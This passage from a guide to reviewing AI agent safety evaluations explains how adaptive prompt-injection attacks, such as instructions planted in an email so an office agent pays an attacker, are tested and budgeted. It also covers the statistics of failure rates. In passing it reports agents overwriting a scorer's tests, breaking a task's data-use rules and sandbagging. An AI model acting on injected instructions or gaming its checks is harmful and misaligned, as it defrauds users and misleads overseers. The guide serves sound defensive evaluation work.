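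Testers should tune attacks against the complete defence, with the filter, model and permissions all in place. An attack tuned only to pass the filter may be too mild to divert the agent, and the filter may block one tuned only against the model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tested Gemini models with their safety classifiers and external injection defences switched off, so its results describe the models alone.

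The report should also give the attack success rate with the defence switched off, for attackers with the same budget. If the attacks also fail without the defence, the success rate with it on provides no evidence about the defence.

The report should state the attacker's budget in attempts, time and money. An attempt by a person is not equivalent to one by a program, because a person may spend an hour on an email that a program drafts in seconds.

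**If the attack's success rate was still rising when the test ended**, the reported rate is only a lower bound, as in a capability test. A plateau is more reassuring, but it may reflect the limits of one method. Nasr and colleagues gave their search up to 800 attempts per case. Its success rate usually levelled off after 100 to 200, but they expect that running several searches in parallel would break more cases.

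**Skilled people.** Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. Each was broken by at least one person, while the search broke 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did. A test with one or two hired experts may therefore miss attacks that a larger group would find.

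**Who chose the attackers?** A vendor that selects and pays its own attackers can pick weak ones or stop them early. Developers should still attack their own defences, because they are often best placed to find the weaknesses, as Nasr and colleagues note. But if customers will rely on a claim, someone else should choose the attackers, or the test should be an open contest with prizes large enough to attract skilled people.

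### Success over repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

An average of 1% can also arise in a very different way. Suppose the assistant handles 100 kinds of task, and the attack always works on one and never on the other 99. The average is still 1%, but more attempts change nothing. The general formula is

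share of tasks broken within *k* attempts = average over tasks of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

where *p*ᵢ is the chance of success per attempt on task *i*. Real systems usually fall between the two extremes. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, which the table compares with some simple assumptions.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
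|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 1% chance per attempt | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| The attack always works on one task in 100 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Every task has a 4.7% chance per attempt | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |

Attackers succeeded in 63% of cases within 100 attempts. If every task had been equally easy to break, they would have succeeded in almost all cases, so some must have been much harder than others. A company needs to know which tasks are vulnerable, because it could require human approval for only those.

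The formula also helps to separate the effect of adapting attacks from the effect of repeating them. For a given average success rate on the first attempt, repetition breaks the most tasks when all tasks are equally vulnerable, so that case sets a ceiling. In *BrowseSafe++*, the fixed attacks succeeded on 0.49% of tasks against GPT-5.5. Repeating them 64 times would break at most about 27% of tasks, and the adaptive attacker broke 65%, so revising the attacks must have helped. For Sonnet 5, the ceiling is about 73% and the adaptive attacker broke 31%, which repetition alone could explain.

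Reports should give attack success rates by number of attempts and by target. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* defines a suitable measure, ARR@k, as the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* adaptive attempts succeeds. Testers can plot it for every *k* up to the maximum number of attempts. They should also list the targets that no attack broke. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), for example, an attack worked in at least one position in the agent's tool outputs in 15 of 20 scenarios, but failed in every position in the other five. Even an attacker who tried every position would have succeeded in only 75% of scenarios.

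A rate per attempt can be especially misleading in a contest. In one of Nasr and colleagues' challenges, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the PromptGuard classifier and 23.8% succeeded with it. The classifier probably didn't help the attackers. The contest rewarded shorter versions of successful attacks, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variants of whatever worked.

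### Unlimited attackers and stated budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large resources because they are testing whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. A developer might object that such a test can't tell good defences from bad ones, since every defence fails against an attacker with unlimited resources. But Nasr and colleagues don't consider a defence secure in any strong sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day.

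The objection is partly wrong, because some limits don't depend on the attacker's effort. An assistant with no payment tool can't send money, however cleverly someone writes the email. Where a defence does depend on effort, a stated attack budget limits what the claim covers. The office assistant's vendor claimed that an outsider who may revise the attack 20 times succeeds in fewer than 2% of tasks. An attacker who needs 800 attempts doesn't refute that claim, because it covers only 20 revisions. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a training method against injection, likewise considers effort as well as success. The method cut adaptive attack success by about a factor of ten, and the attacks that still succeeded took more effort.

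The attacker's budget should include practice attempts. A thief who buys a copy of the assistant can make 800 attempts in private and then send the victim a single email, so a limit of 20 emails is realistic only if the attacker can't practise elsewhere. Cost should also be counted per victim, because an attacker who spends £2,000 developing an email would lose money by stealing one £500 payment but profit if the same email works on 100 customers.

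*SecPO* reports that, on one benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded, so many users would have seen nothing wrong. This is a reason to doubt the argument, sometimes made by vendors, that users would notice the attacks and stop them, which would limit the number of attempts.

When a strong attack fails, the reviewer can accept the claim for attackers with no more budget or knowledge than the one tested. If the testers used only a static set of attacks, the results support the claim only for those attacks. If the adaptive attacks also failed with the defence off, the result is inconclusive.

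### Questions for the reviewer

- Did the testers write the attacks before or after they knew the defence, and does the claim go beyond a static set?
- How much did the attacker know, and could a real attacker learn more?
- Did the testers tune the attacks against the complete product, and how often do the attacks succeed with the defence off?
- Do the static and adaptive rates cover the same cases, and which is higher?
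- What was the budget in attempts, time and money, and does it allow for rehearsal on another copy?
- Did the adaptive attacker do better than plain repetition, and was success still rising when testing stopped?
- Did skilled people take part, and who chose them?
- Can you see success by number of attempts and by target, including the targets that nobody broke?

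## Sample size, repeated runs and uncertainty

Suppose the office assistant's vendor runs 100 invoice tasks five times each, and the assistant pays the attacker in 50 of the 500 runs. The failure rate is 10%, but its margin of error depends on what the vendor wants to estimate.

| Quantity | What could have turned out differently | Estimate with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on these 100 tasks | The runs | 10%, give or take 1.7 points |
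| Failure rate on all tasks of this kind | The runs and the choice of tasks | 10%, give or take 4.8 points |
| Failure rate on one task that went wrong in 2 of its 5 runs | That task's runs | 40%, but anywhere from 12% to 77% |

(The first two margins assume a within-task correlation of 0.6, a quantity explained below.)

In 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues). NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

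For a regression test, the rate on these tasks is enough. A claim about a product needs the wider margin, because customers will bring invoices that weren't in the test. Even that margin covers only random sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought much of this method to language models, treats test questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Safety testers write their tasks instead of drawing them at random, so if nobody wrote a task with an attachment, no interval accounts for how the agent handles attachments.

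### What zero failures can show

If an agent fails with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 50 clean runs, the bound is 5.8%. An agent that failed more often than that would have got through all 50 less than one time in twenty. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *np* is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. This gives the *rule of three*:

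upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

To bring the bound below 1%, the vendor needs about 300 clean runs. If the agent fails during the test, the vendor needs more:

| Failures observed | Independent runs needed to bound the rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A plan that allows no failures can reject agents that meet the required failure rate. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The vendor should therefore choose a larger test in advance and state how many failures the plan allows.

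The vendor also can't discard a bad batch and start counting again. If the true failure rate is 5%, a batch of 50 runs has an 8% chance of showing no failures, so a vendor who runs ten batches has a 55% chance of getting at least one clean batch to report. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against selecting results in this way after seeing them. The bound also holds only if the agent could have failed in every run, so broken attacks don't count towards the 300.

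### Wilson intervals for rare failures

The usual 95% interval for a rate *p̂* observed in *n* runs is

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* ]

The standard 95% confidence interval for a failure rate, the Wald interval, relies on the normal approximation, which works badly when failures are rare. With no failures, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the agent were certain never to fail. With 2 failures in 100 runs, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%, although a failure rate can't be negative.

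Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated many evaluations with known true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. These intervals are much less reliable for rare events. If the true failure rate is 1%, a test with 100 runs has a 37% chance of recording no failures, which gives a zero-width interval. At that failure rate, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

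A *Wilson interval* contains every rate that is compatible with the result, using the standard error that each candidate rate would itself produce. With *z* = 1.96, its ends are

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √[ *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ] ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 2 failures in 100 runs, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. A Wilson interval never extends below zero or shrinks to zero width. When the true failure rate is 1%, a Wilson interval from 100 runs contains it about 92% of the time, which is short of 95% but far better than the normal approximation's 63%. Li and colleagues used Wilson intervals when they compared twelve models on four safety benchmarks.

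The Clopper–Pearson interval is a stricter alternative that guarantees at least 95% coverage. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary, but a reviewer of a safety claim may prefer the wider interval. The zero-failure bound above is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

### Why 500 runs may count as 147

Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If an assistant handling a caterer's invoice pays an attacker in one run, it will probably do so again, so repeating that task adds less information than running a new one.

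The *within-task correlation*, or intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, where knowing the task does not help predict the outcome, to 1, where each task always gives the same result. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tests. The models were consistent on each question about tables of data but did better on some questions than others. Scores varied less between questions about logical validity, and the models were less consistent on each one.

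With *m* runs of each task and a within-task correlation of ρ, the *design effect* is

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect. If 100 tasks are run five times each and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4, so the 500 runs provide as much information as about 147 independent ones.

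A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times per question in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining information. With correlations in the GAIA range, the vendor's 500 runs would give as much information as 122 to 226 independent runs. Both tests measure ability rather than safety, so testers should estimate the correlation from their own safety data where they can.

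#### Standard errors clustered by task

Testers don't need to calculate the correlation to get a correct margin. When every task has the same number of runs, they can average the runs of each task and treat the 100 averages as the data:

standard error = (standard deviation of the task averages) / √(number of tasks)

This is the simplest form of *clustered standard error*. In the vendor's example, it gives the margin of 4.8 points, whereas mistakenly treating all 500 runs as independent would give 2.6. Mustahsan and colleagues make this mistake in the formula they print, although later in the same paper they warn against pooling runs.

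Tasks can also form clusters. If the vendor made the 100 invoices from 20 email templates, the invoices from each template form a cluster. Miller found that accounting for clustering made the standard error three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and almost twice as large on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

When there are no failures, nobody can estimate the correlation between runs of the same task from the data. If the assistant is safe in all 500 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6% if the runs are independent and 3% if every task always gives the same result. A cautious reviewer should use 3%, which comes from counting tasks instead of runs.

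#### More tasks or more runs

The variance of the estimated rate for the wider population has two parts:

variance = (between-task variance)/*n* + (within-task variance)/(*nT*)

where *n* is the number of tasks and *T* the number of runs of each. For a fixed total number of runs, the second part doesn't change, so spreading the runs over more tasks always helps. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 tasks run 4 times give a 68% smaller standard error than 10 tasks run 40 times. They assume that tasks differ more than their own measurements suggest, but with a correlation of 0.6 the reduction is still 66%.

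Rerunning the same tasks soon adds little precision. With 100 tasks and a correlation of 0.6 between runs of the same task, even an unlimited number of runs is worth no more than 167 independent ones. This calculation leaves out the effort of writing a sound new task, which is usually much greater than that of a rerun. Once testers have used all their sound tasks, reruns are the only way to gain precision. Reruns also show which tasks the agent fails only some of the time.

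### How much identical runs differ

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The gap between each combination's lowest and highest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

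Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation between runs, though in theory it should make a model deterministic. Rounding in parallel calculations and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and later steps build on that change. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then in one run the agent searched a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

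Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the system being tested. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Safety testers should use the same temperature as the product.

Some studies find less variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times for two models and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. Judging the same transcripts three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79, and neither source of variation changed the models' ranking. However, three repeats give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. An estimate of 1.21 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.6.

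A steady average can also hide unstable tasks. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test points gave mixed results, while 15 passed every time and one failed every time. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's score on the same task ranged from 0 to 0.679 across three runs, although the testers reset the environment each time.

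The most intensive study, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), covers a single task, in which agents improve a program that predicts flight delays. It ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. On the accuracy measure, identical runs of the median pairing varied more (a standard deviation of 0.0107) than the six pairings' averages did (0.0095). Comparisons using three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28–44% of the time.

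The more important result for a safety reviewer is that the agent's program broke the task's rules on data use in 10 of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores. At that rate, about 3%, someone who ran an agent three times would have a 91% chance of seeing no violation.

Repeated runs from a single afternoon can miss variation in a hosted model's load and routing, so testers should spread them over several days if the product will run on a hosted model.

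#### The worst run

A report should give the worst complete pass through the tasks as well as the mean, because a customer who gets a bad run can't average it with better ones. It must also give the number of passes, because the worst result tends to be worse with more passes even if the agent doesn't change. On average, the worst of five passes will be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean failure rate, and the worst of ten about 1.5.

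The share of tasks with at least one failure is often more useful than the average failure rate. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting *pass^k*, the share of tasks that an agent passes in all *k* attempts. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% in all five. If passing means behaving safely, 1 − pass^k is the share of tasks that went wrong at least once. This measure describes repeated ordinary use but doesn't account for attackers, who can adapt between attempts.

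### Comparing two systems

Suppose assistants A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once. A fails 20 and B fails 10. If the reviewer has only these totals, the difference in failure rates is 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 10.1, so B's advantage could be due to chance.

A *paired analysis* compares the two systems task by task. Suppose both fail on 8 of the tasks, A alone fails on 12 and B alone on 2. The 8 shared failures show that some tasks are hard for both, and they say nothing about which assistant is safer. *McNemar's test* therefore uses only the tasks on which the results differ:

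χ² = (|12 − 2| − 1)² / (12 + 2) = 5.8

This χ² value exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The interval for the difference narrows to between 1.4 and 8.6 points. If the assistants had shared only one failure, the same totals would have given a χ² of 2.9, which isn't significant. A reviewer needs the results for each task to make this calculation. If the testers ran each task several times, they should analyse the differences between the two assistants' averages on each task.

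#### How many runs a comparison needs

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, an unpaired comparison of two failure rates needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent runs per system. To tell 5% from 10%, that is about 430. With five runs per task and a design effect of 3.4, it becomes about 1,470 runs per system, spread over almost 300 tasks. Telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 independent runs per system. A vendor who tests two versions on 100 tasks and finds "no significant difference" has shown very little.

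Pairing removes much of the variation between tasks but leaves the noise between runs, so it reduces these numbers and makes reruns more worthwhile. In Miller's example of 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten cuts the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions, but the correlation assumed in that example implies a smaller variance, which lowers the requirement to about 730.

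The number of runs needed depends on what is being estimated. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement on the same 500 tasks takes about 9 complete passes per agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. More passes can't show whether the improvement would hold on other tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the agents apart on their one task would take 39 to 113 runs of each.

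Official guidance doesn't set a minimum sample size. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is written for outside evaluators and tells them to balance statistical power against budget. Agentic and propensity evaluations are outside its scope, though it says its practices apply to many agentic evaluations.

#### Many comparisons

Comparing two equally safe assistants in ten independent risk categories, each at the 5% level, gives a 40% chance of at least one false "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.5% in this example. The stricter threshold makes real differences harder to detect, so testers should name one main comparison in advance and label the others exploratory. The number of comparisons used in the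 correction has to include any that the testers made but left out of the report.

### Where frequentist and Bayesian advice differ

A 95% frequentist interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. A 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, given the data and a *prior*, which describes what the analyst considered plausible beforehand.

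For a single rate and independent runs, Bayesian and frequentist methods give almost the same upper bound. After 50 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 5.7% with a prior that treats all rates as equally likely, and 5.8% with the frequentist formula. The Bayesian analysis also gives the probability that the failure rate exceeds a given threshold, which decision-makers often ask for. Under that prior, there is still a 60% probability that the rate exceeds 1%.

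Miller recommends computing confidence intervals from the normal approximation with clustered standard errors, assuming a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals were too narrow in small clustered samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the clusters was reliable at every size they tried. Their main simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian model because they drew the true rates from the model's own priors. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the model generally still did at least as well as the normal approximation.

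UK AISI researchers also favour Bayesian models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) presents software for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points per group. It uses *partial pooling*, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data. Suppose the assistant fails 10% of all tests but none of its four memory tests. Partial pooling would estimate its failure rate on memory tasks at between 0% and 10%, which is more believable than 0%.

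Luettgau and colleagues argue that estimating all groups in one model removes the need for a separate correction for multiple comparisons, because pooling already moves extreme estimates towards the average. That holds only to the extent that the model fits the data, and no model can account for results that the testers left out. Pooling can also understate a real danger. If an assistant fails six of ten privacy tests but very few others, the model may lower its estimated privacy failure rate towards the average. The reviewer should ask for the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

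The main objection to Bayesian methods is that the analyst chooses the prior. Suppose the vendor uses a prior equivalent to having already seen 98 clean runs. After 50 real clean runs, its upper bound is 2.0% instead of 5.7%, with no extra testing. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this by using broad priors that favour no particular rate. NIST finds that *mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each question, give narrower intervals than simple averages when well specified, but require more assumptions.

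A vendor has an interest in the result, so a reviewer should accept an informative prior only if someone independent chose it before the test. For a single rate, a Wilson interval is easier to check. For many small groups, a hierarchical model is probably the better choice if the report states its priors and shows that a second reasonable set of priors leads to the same conclusion.

### Crashes, refusals and unreadable outputs

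Some runs end without a usable result. Dropping them assumes that they would have resembled the rest, but an attack may itself have caused the crash. The safer method is to calculate the failure rate twice, counting the unresolved runs first as all safe and then as all unsafe:

lowest rate = failures / all runs

highest rate = (failures + unresolved runs) / all runs

Suppose the assistant paid the attacker in 12 of 600 runs and another 18 crashed. The rate is between 2% and 5%, depending on how many of the crashed runs would have ended in payment. To account for chance as well, the reviewer can take the lower end of the Wilson interval for 12 failures and the upper end of the one for 30. If the 600 runs were independent, that gives a range of 1.1% to 7.0%. The results therefore support a claim of "under 8%" whatever is assumed about the crashes, but they are inconclusive for a claim of "under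 3%".

Wang and colleagues calculated bounds on the attack success rate for InjecAgent, where one model gave only 116 valid outputs on 300 items. If attacks succeeded in 12 of those 116 outputs, the rate over valid outputs would be 10%. Over all 300 items, the rate would be 4% if every attack with an invalid output had failed, and 65% if every one had succeeded.

How to count a refusal depends on the claim. If the claim is about how a model responds to harmful requests, a refusal is a safe result. If the claim is that a model *can't* carry out an attack, a refusal doesn't settle the question, and testers should count the run as unresolved. They should also include a run in the bounds if they can't tell whether the model refused or malfunctioned.

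Testers can narrow wide bounds by fixing the fault and repeating each affected run once. They should also report the original outcomes, and they shouldn't keep rerunning a case until it comes out safe. If the evaluation compares two systems, A and B, the reviewer should check whether the ranking stays the same when all of A's unresolved runs count as safe and all of B's as unsafe, and vice versa.

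### What a results table must contain

The table below completes the vendor's example with invented figures.

| Line | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Share of runs in which the assistant pays the attacker, over invoice tasks of this kind |
| Sample | 100 tasks from 100 templates, 5 runs each, fixed before testing |
| Failures | 50 of 500 runs |
| Rate and 95% interval | 10% (6% to 16%), Wilson interval with an effective sample of 147 |
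| Each complete pass | 8%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 12%; worst 12% |
| Tasks with any failure | 18 of 100, of which 4 failed every time |
| Unresolved runs | 10 crashes; 10% if all safe, 12% if all unsafe |
| Comparison | 3 points lower than the previous version on the same tasks (95% interval from 1 point higher to 7 lower); the only comparison made |
| Scoring | Fixed rule; a judge would require its error rates and a wider interval |

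### Questions for the reviewer

- Does the interval describe these tasks, a wider population of tasks or repeated runs of one task, and which does the claim need?
- If there were no failures, what is the upper bound when you count tasks instead of runs?
- Did the testers fix the number of runs in advance and report every batch?
- Do any tasks share a template, and does the standard error allow for it?
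- How far apart were the complete passes, and which tasks failed only some of the time?
- For a comparison, can you see the results task by task, and was the test large enough to detect a difference that matters?
- How many comparisons did the testers make, including unreported ones?
- If the analysis is Bayesian, who chose the prior, and does another reasonable one change the conclusion?
- Does the claim survive if every unresolved run counts as unsafe?

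## Reaching a verdict, with two worked reviews

The seven checks usually give mixed results. An evaluation may have sound tasks but a poor judge, or careful statistics but weak attacks. The verdict depends on how each failure affects the claim, not on the number of failures.

### Adding up points

Zhu and colleagues scored benchmarks on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist by giving one point for each item satisfied, then averaging the points over the applicable items in each part of the checklist. With this method, two reviewers should reach similar scores, a developer can see what to repair, and a reviewer who dislikes a result has little room to bias the score.

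An average score can't serve as a verdict, because a single fault can ruin a result. SWE-Lancer, for example, let agents overwrite the scorer's tests. A benchmark with that fault would still score 90% on task validity if it met the other nine of the ten items.

Points also don't show how large a fault is. In τ-bench's airline section, the fault that rewards doing nothing affects 38% of tasks, while another, which rewards an agent for printing the entire database, affects 2%. In experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that weak tests led KernelBench to overstate performance by about 31 percentage points, while WebArena's scoring faults added at most 5.2.

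The alternative is to treat some failures as decisive. Its main weakness is that it gives the reviewer more discretion, so someone who dislikes a product could call any fault decisive. To guard against that, the reviewer should explain how the fault changes the result and estimate how many runs it affects. It also helps to write down which failures would be decisive before looking at the score. Points are still a good way to track whether a benchmark improves between versions.

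### Failures that void, narrow or need disclosure

For each failure, the reviewer can ask how bad its effect could plausibly be and whether the claim would still hold if it were that bad.

| Effect on the claim | Typical failures | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Voids the result | The agent can change its own score; no attack could have worked; the scorer can't detect the harm | Rejects the result as evidence for this claim |
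| Narrows the claim | The attackers never revised their attacks; the judge misses a known share of failures; the test used fewer tools than the product | Recalculates the rate or rewrites the claim |
| Needs disclosure | A few runs crashed, but the claim holds even if all of them were unsafe | Accepts the claim and states the fault beside it |

The same fault can belong in any row, depending on the claim. For example, a static attack set only needs to be disclosed if the claim is that an update hasn't undone earlier protection. If the claim is that the system resists prompt injection, the claim needs to be narrowed. If the claim is about attackers who adapt, the result isn't valid evidence for it.

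The direction of a judge's errors also affects the verdict. A judge that raises many false alarms makes an agent look less safe than it is. If the measured failure rate is still under the limit, the results still support the claim, and the paper only needs to disclose the false alarms.

Small faults can add up, so the reviewer should correct for them all in one calculation before comparing the result with the claim. Each fault can look harmless when checked alone, as the first review below shows.

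Sometimes the reviewer can't find out whether a fault exists. If the claim would hold even in the worst plausible case, the missing evidence only needs to be disclosed. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive" rather than "invalid", because the missing evidence might support the claim.

### What three published standards ask for

A reviewer can judge only what a report discloses, and three published lists set out what it should disclose. Li and colleagues propose eight items for new safety benchmarks, and OpenAI proposes six for outside evaluations of frontier models. The reporting part of the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, in the version published by UIUC Kang Lab, has 13.

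| What the report should give | Li and colleagues | OpenAI | Agentic Benchmark Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim or property tested | No | Yes | Yes |
| Threat model and the agent's authority | Yes | Partly: tools and safeguards | No |
| Exact system tested | No | Yes | Partly: whether it is a model or an agent framework |
| Realism of the environment | Yes | Partly: how closely the test reflects the claim | No |
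| Budget in tokens, attempts, time and cost | No | Yes | No |
| Usefulness beside safety | Yes, with over-refusal | Partly: refusals that distort the result | No |
| Severity of harm | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence that the judge is accurate | Yes | No | Elsewhere, under outcome validity |
| Confidence intervals or similar statistics | Yes, with variance between runs | No | Yes |
| Checks for contamination | No | Yes | Yes |
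| Checks for evaluation awareness and sandbagging | No | Yes | No |
| Known flaws and their effect on the score | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation with general capability | Yes | No | No |
| Scores of people and of a do-nothing agent | No | No | Yes |
| Public tasks and code | No | Partly: a description of the tasks | Yes |

The differences partly reflect the intended readers. Li and colleagues, like the checklist, address benchmark builders, who can't know what budget a later tester will allow. OpenAI addresses people testing a particular system, for whom the budget is essential.

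No row has an unqualified "yes" for all three lists, so a report can fully meet one standard and still omit something a reviewer needs. A report with OpenAI's six items might give a failure rate without an uncertainty interval, and one with Li and colleagues' eight might omit the attacker's budget. None of the lists explicitly includes whether the attackers adapted to the defence, though OpenAI's item on elicitation methods comes close. None includes per-task results either, which a reviewer needs for a paired comparison or a clustered standard error.

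### When evidence is withheld for security reasons

OpenAI's list applies "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". That exception is reasonable for private test items and for attacks that still work.

Few other parts of a report need to be secret. The vendor can state the number of tasks, the number of attempts, the budget, the scoring rule and the judge's error rates without revealing how to attack the product. A reviewer should be suspicious of a report that withholds these for security reasons.

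For evidence that does need protection, the reviewer can ask for a substitute:

- An independent expert reads a random sample of the attacks and transcripts, and signs a statement of what they checked and found.
- The vendor shows the reviewer redacted transcripts, with the wording of the attack removed but the tool calls left in.
- The vendor publishes a cryptographic hash of the attack files now and the files themselves once it has fixed the weakness. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code.

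The hash proves only that nobody altered the files after publication, so it works best when an expert also reads the attacks to judge whether they were good.

If the vendor offers no substitute for the hidden evidence, any part of the claim that depends on it is inconclusive, but the reviewer can still accept the rest. For example, if a vendor reveals its scoring and statistics but not its attacks, the reviewer can accept that the agent resisted 590 of 600 attempts without accepting that the attempts resembled those of a skilled attacker.

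Commercial confidentiality is a weaker reason than security for withholding material from reviewers. A vendor may not want competitors to see its system prompt, but a customer's reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement and read it.

### The objection that checklists reward box-ticking

A developer who knows the checklist can write the report to fit it. For example, UIUC Kang Lab's form includes an item for a qualitative discussion of flaws that the developer couldn't avoid, and a single vague paragraph would probably earn the point. The developer might also focus on the listed items and neglect faults that the checklist omits.

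The objection is sound against a checklist that accepts assertions, because anyone can write "We considered trivial agents" without running one. A result such as "The do-nothing agent completed 0 of 120 tasks, and here are the logs" is much harder to fake, because anyone with the task files can rerun the agent. A reviewer should therefore count an item as met only if the report supplies a number, a file or a log, and should rerun at least one of the checks.

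That doesn't help with unlisted faults. The best protection against those is probably to read transcripts and follow up any odd result, which is how the second review below begins. But reviewers without a checklist also miss faults, including some that take only minutes to find, so a checklist should be the minimum.

### First review: "resists 98% of prompt injections"

The vendor and figures in this review are invented. The vendor says its office agent "resists 98% of prompt injections". For each of 120 tasks, the testers planted one instruction in an incoming email and ran the task five times. A model judge flagged 12 successful attacks in the 600 runs, a rate of 2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be 1.1% to 3.5%, and the claim would look well supported.

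**The tasks.** The reviewer asks for control runs with no attack, in which the user requests the same action that the attacker wanted. On 30 of the 120 tasks, the agent never managed it, so the 150 attacked runs of those tasks provide no evidence of resistance. All 12 successes fall in the other 450 runs:

12 / 450 = 2.7%

**The scoring.** People read the 12 flagged runs and confirmed every one, so the judge raised no false alarms. The testers then gave it 50 transcripts of attacks that had certainly succeeded, and it flagged 30. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.60. With no false alarms, correcting the rate just means dividing by the sensitivity:

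2.7% / 0.60 = 4.4%

That is about 20 successful attacks, of which the judge missed eight.

The 12 flagged successes came from only five tasks, with 4, 3, 3, 1 and 1 successes in five runs each. This pattern gives a within-task correlation of about 0.5 and a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 450 runs carry about as much information as 150 independent runs. The Wilson interval for an observed rate of 2.7% in 150 runs is 1.0% to 6.7%. Dividing both ends by 0.60 gives 1.7% to 11.1%.

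| Step | Calculation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| As the vendor reported it | 12 / 600 | 2.0% |
| Only tasks the agent can do | 12 / 450 | 2.7% |
| Adding the attacks that the judge missed | 2.7% / 0.60 | 4.4% |
| 95% interval for tasks of this kind | 1.0% to 6.7%, divided by 0.60 | 1.7% to 11.1% |

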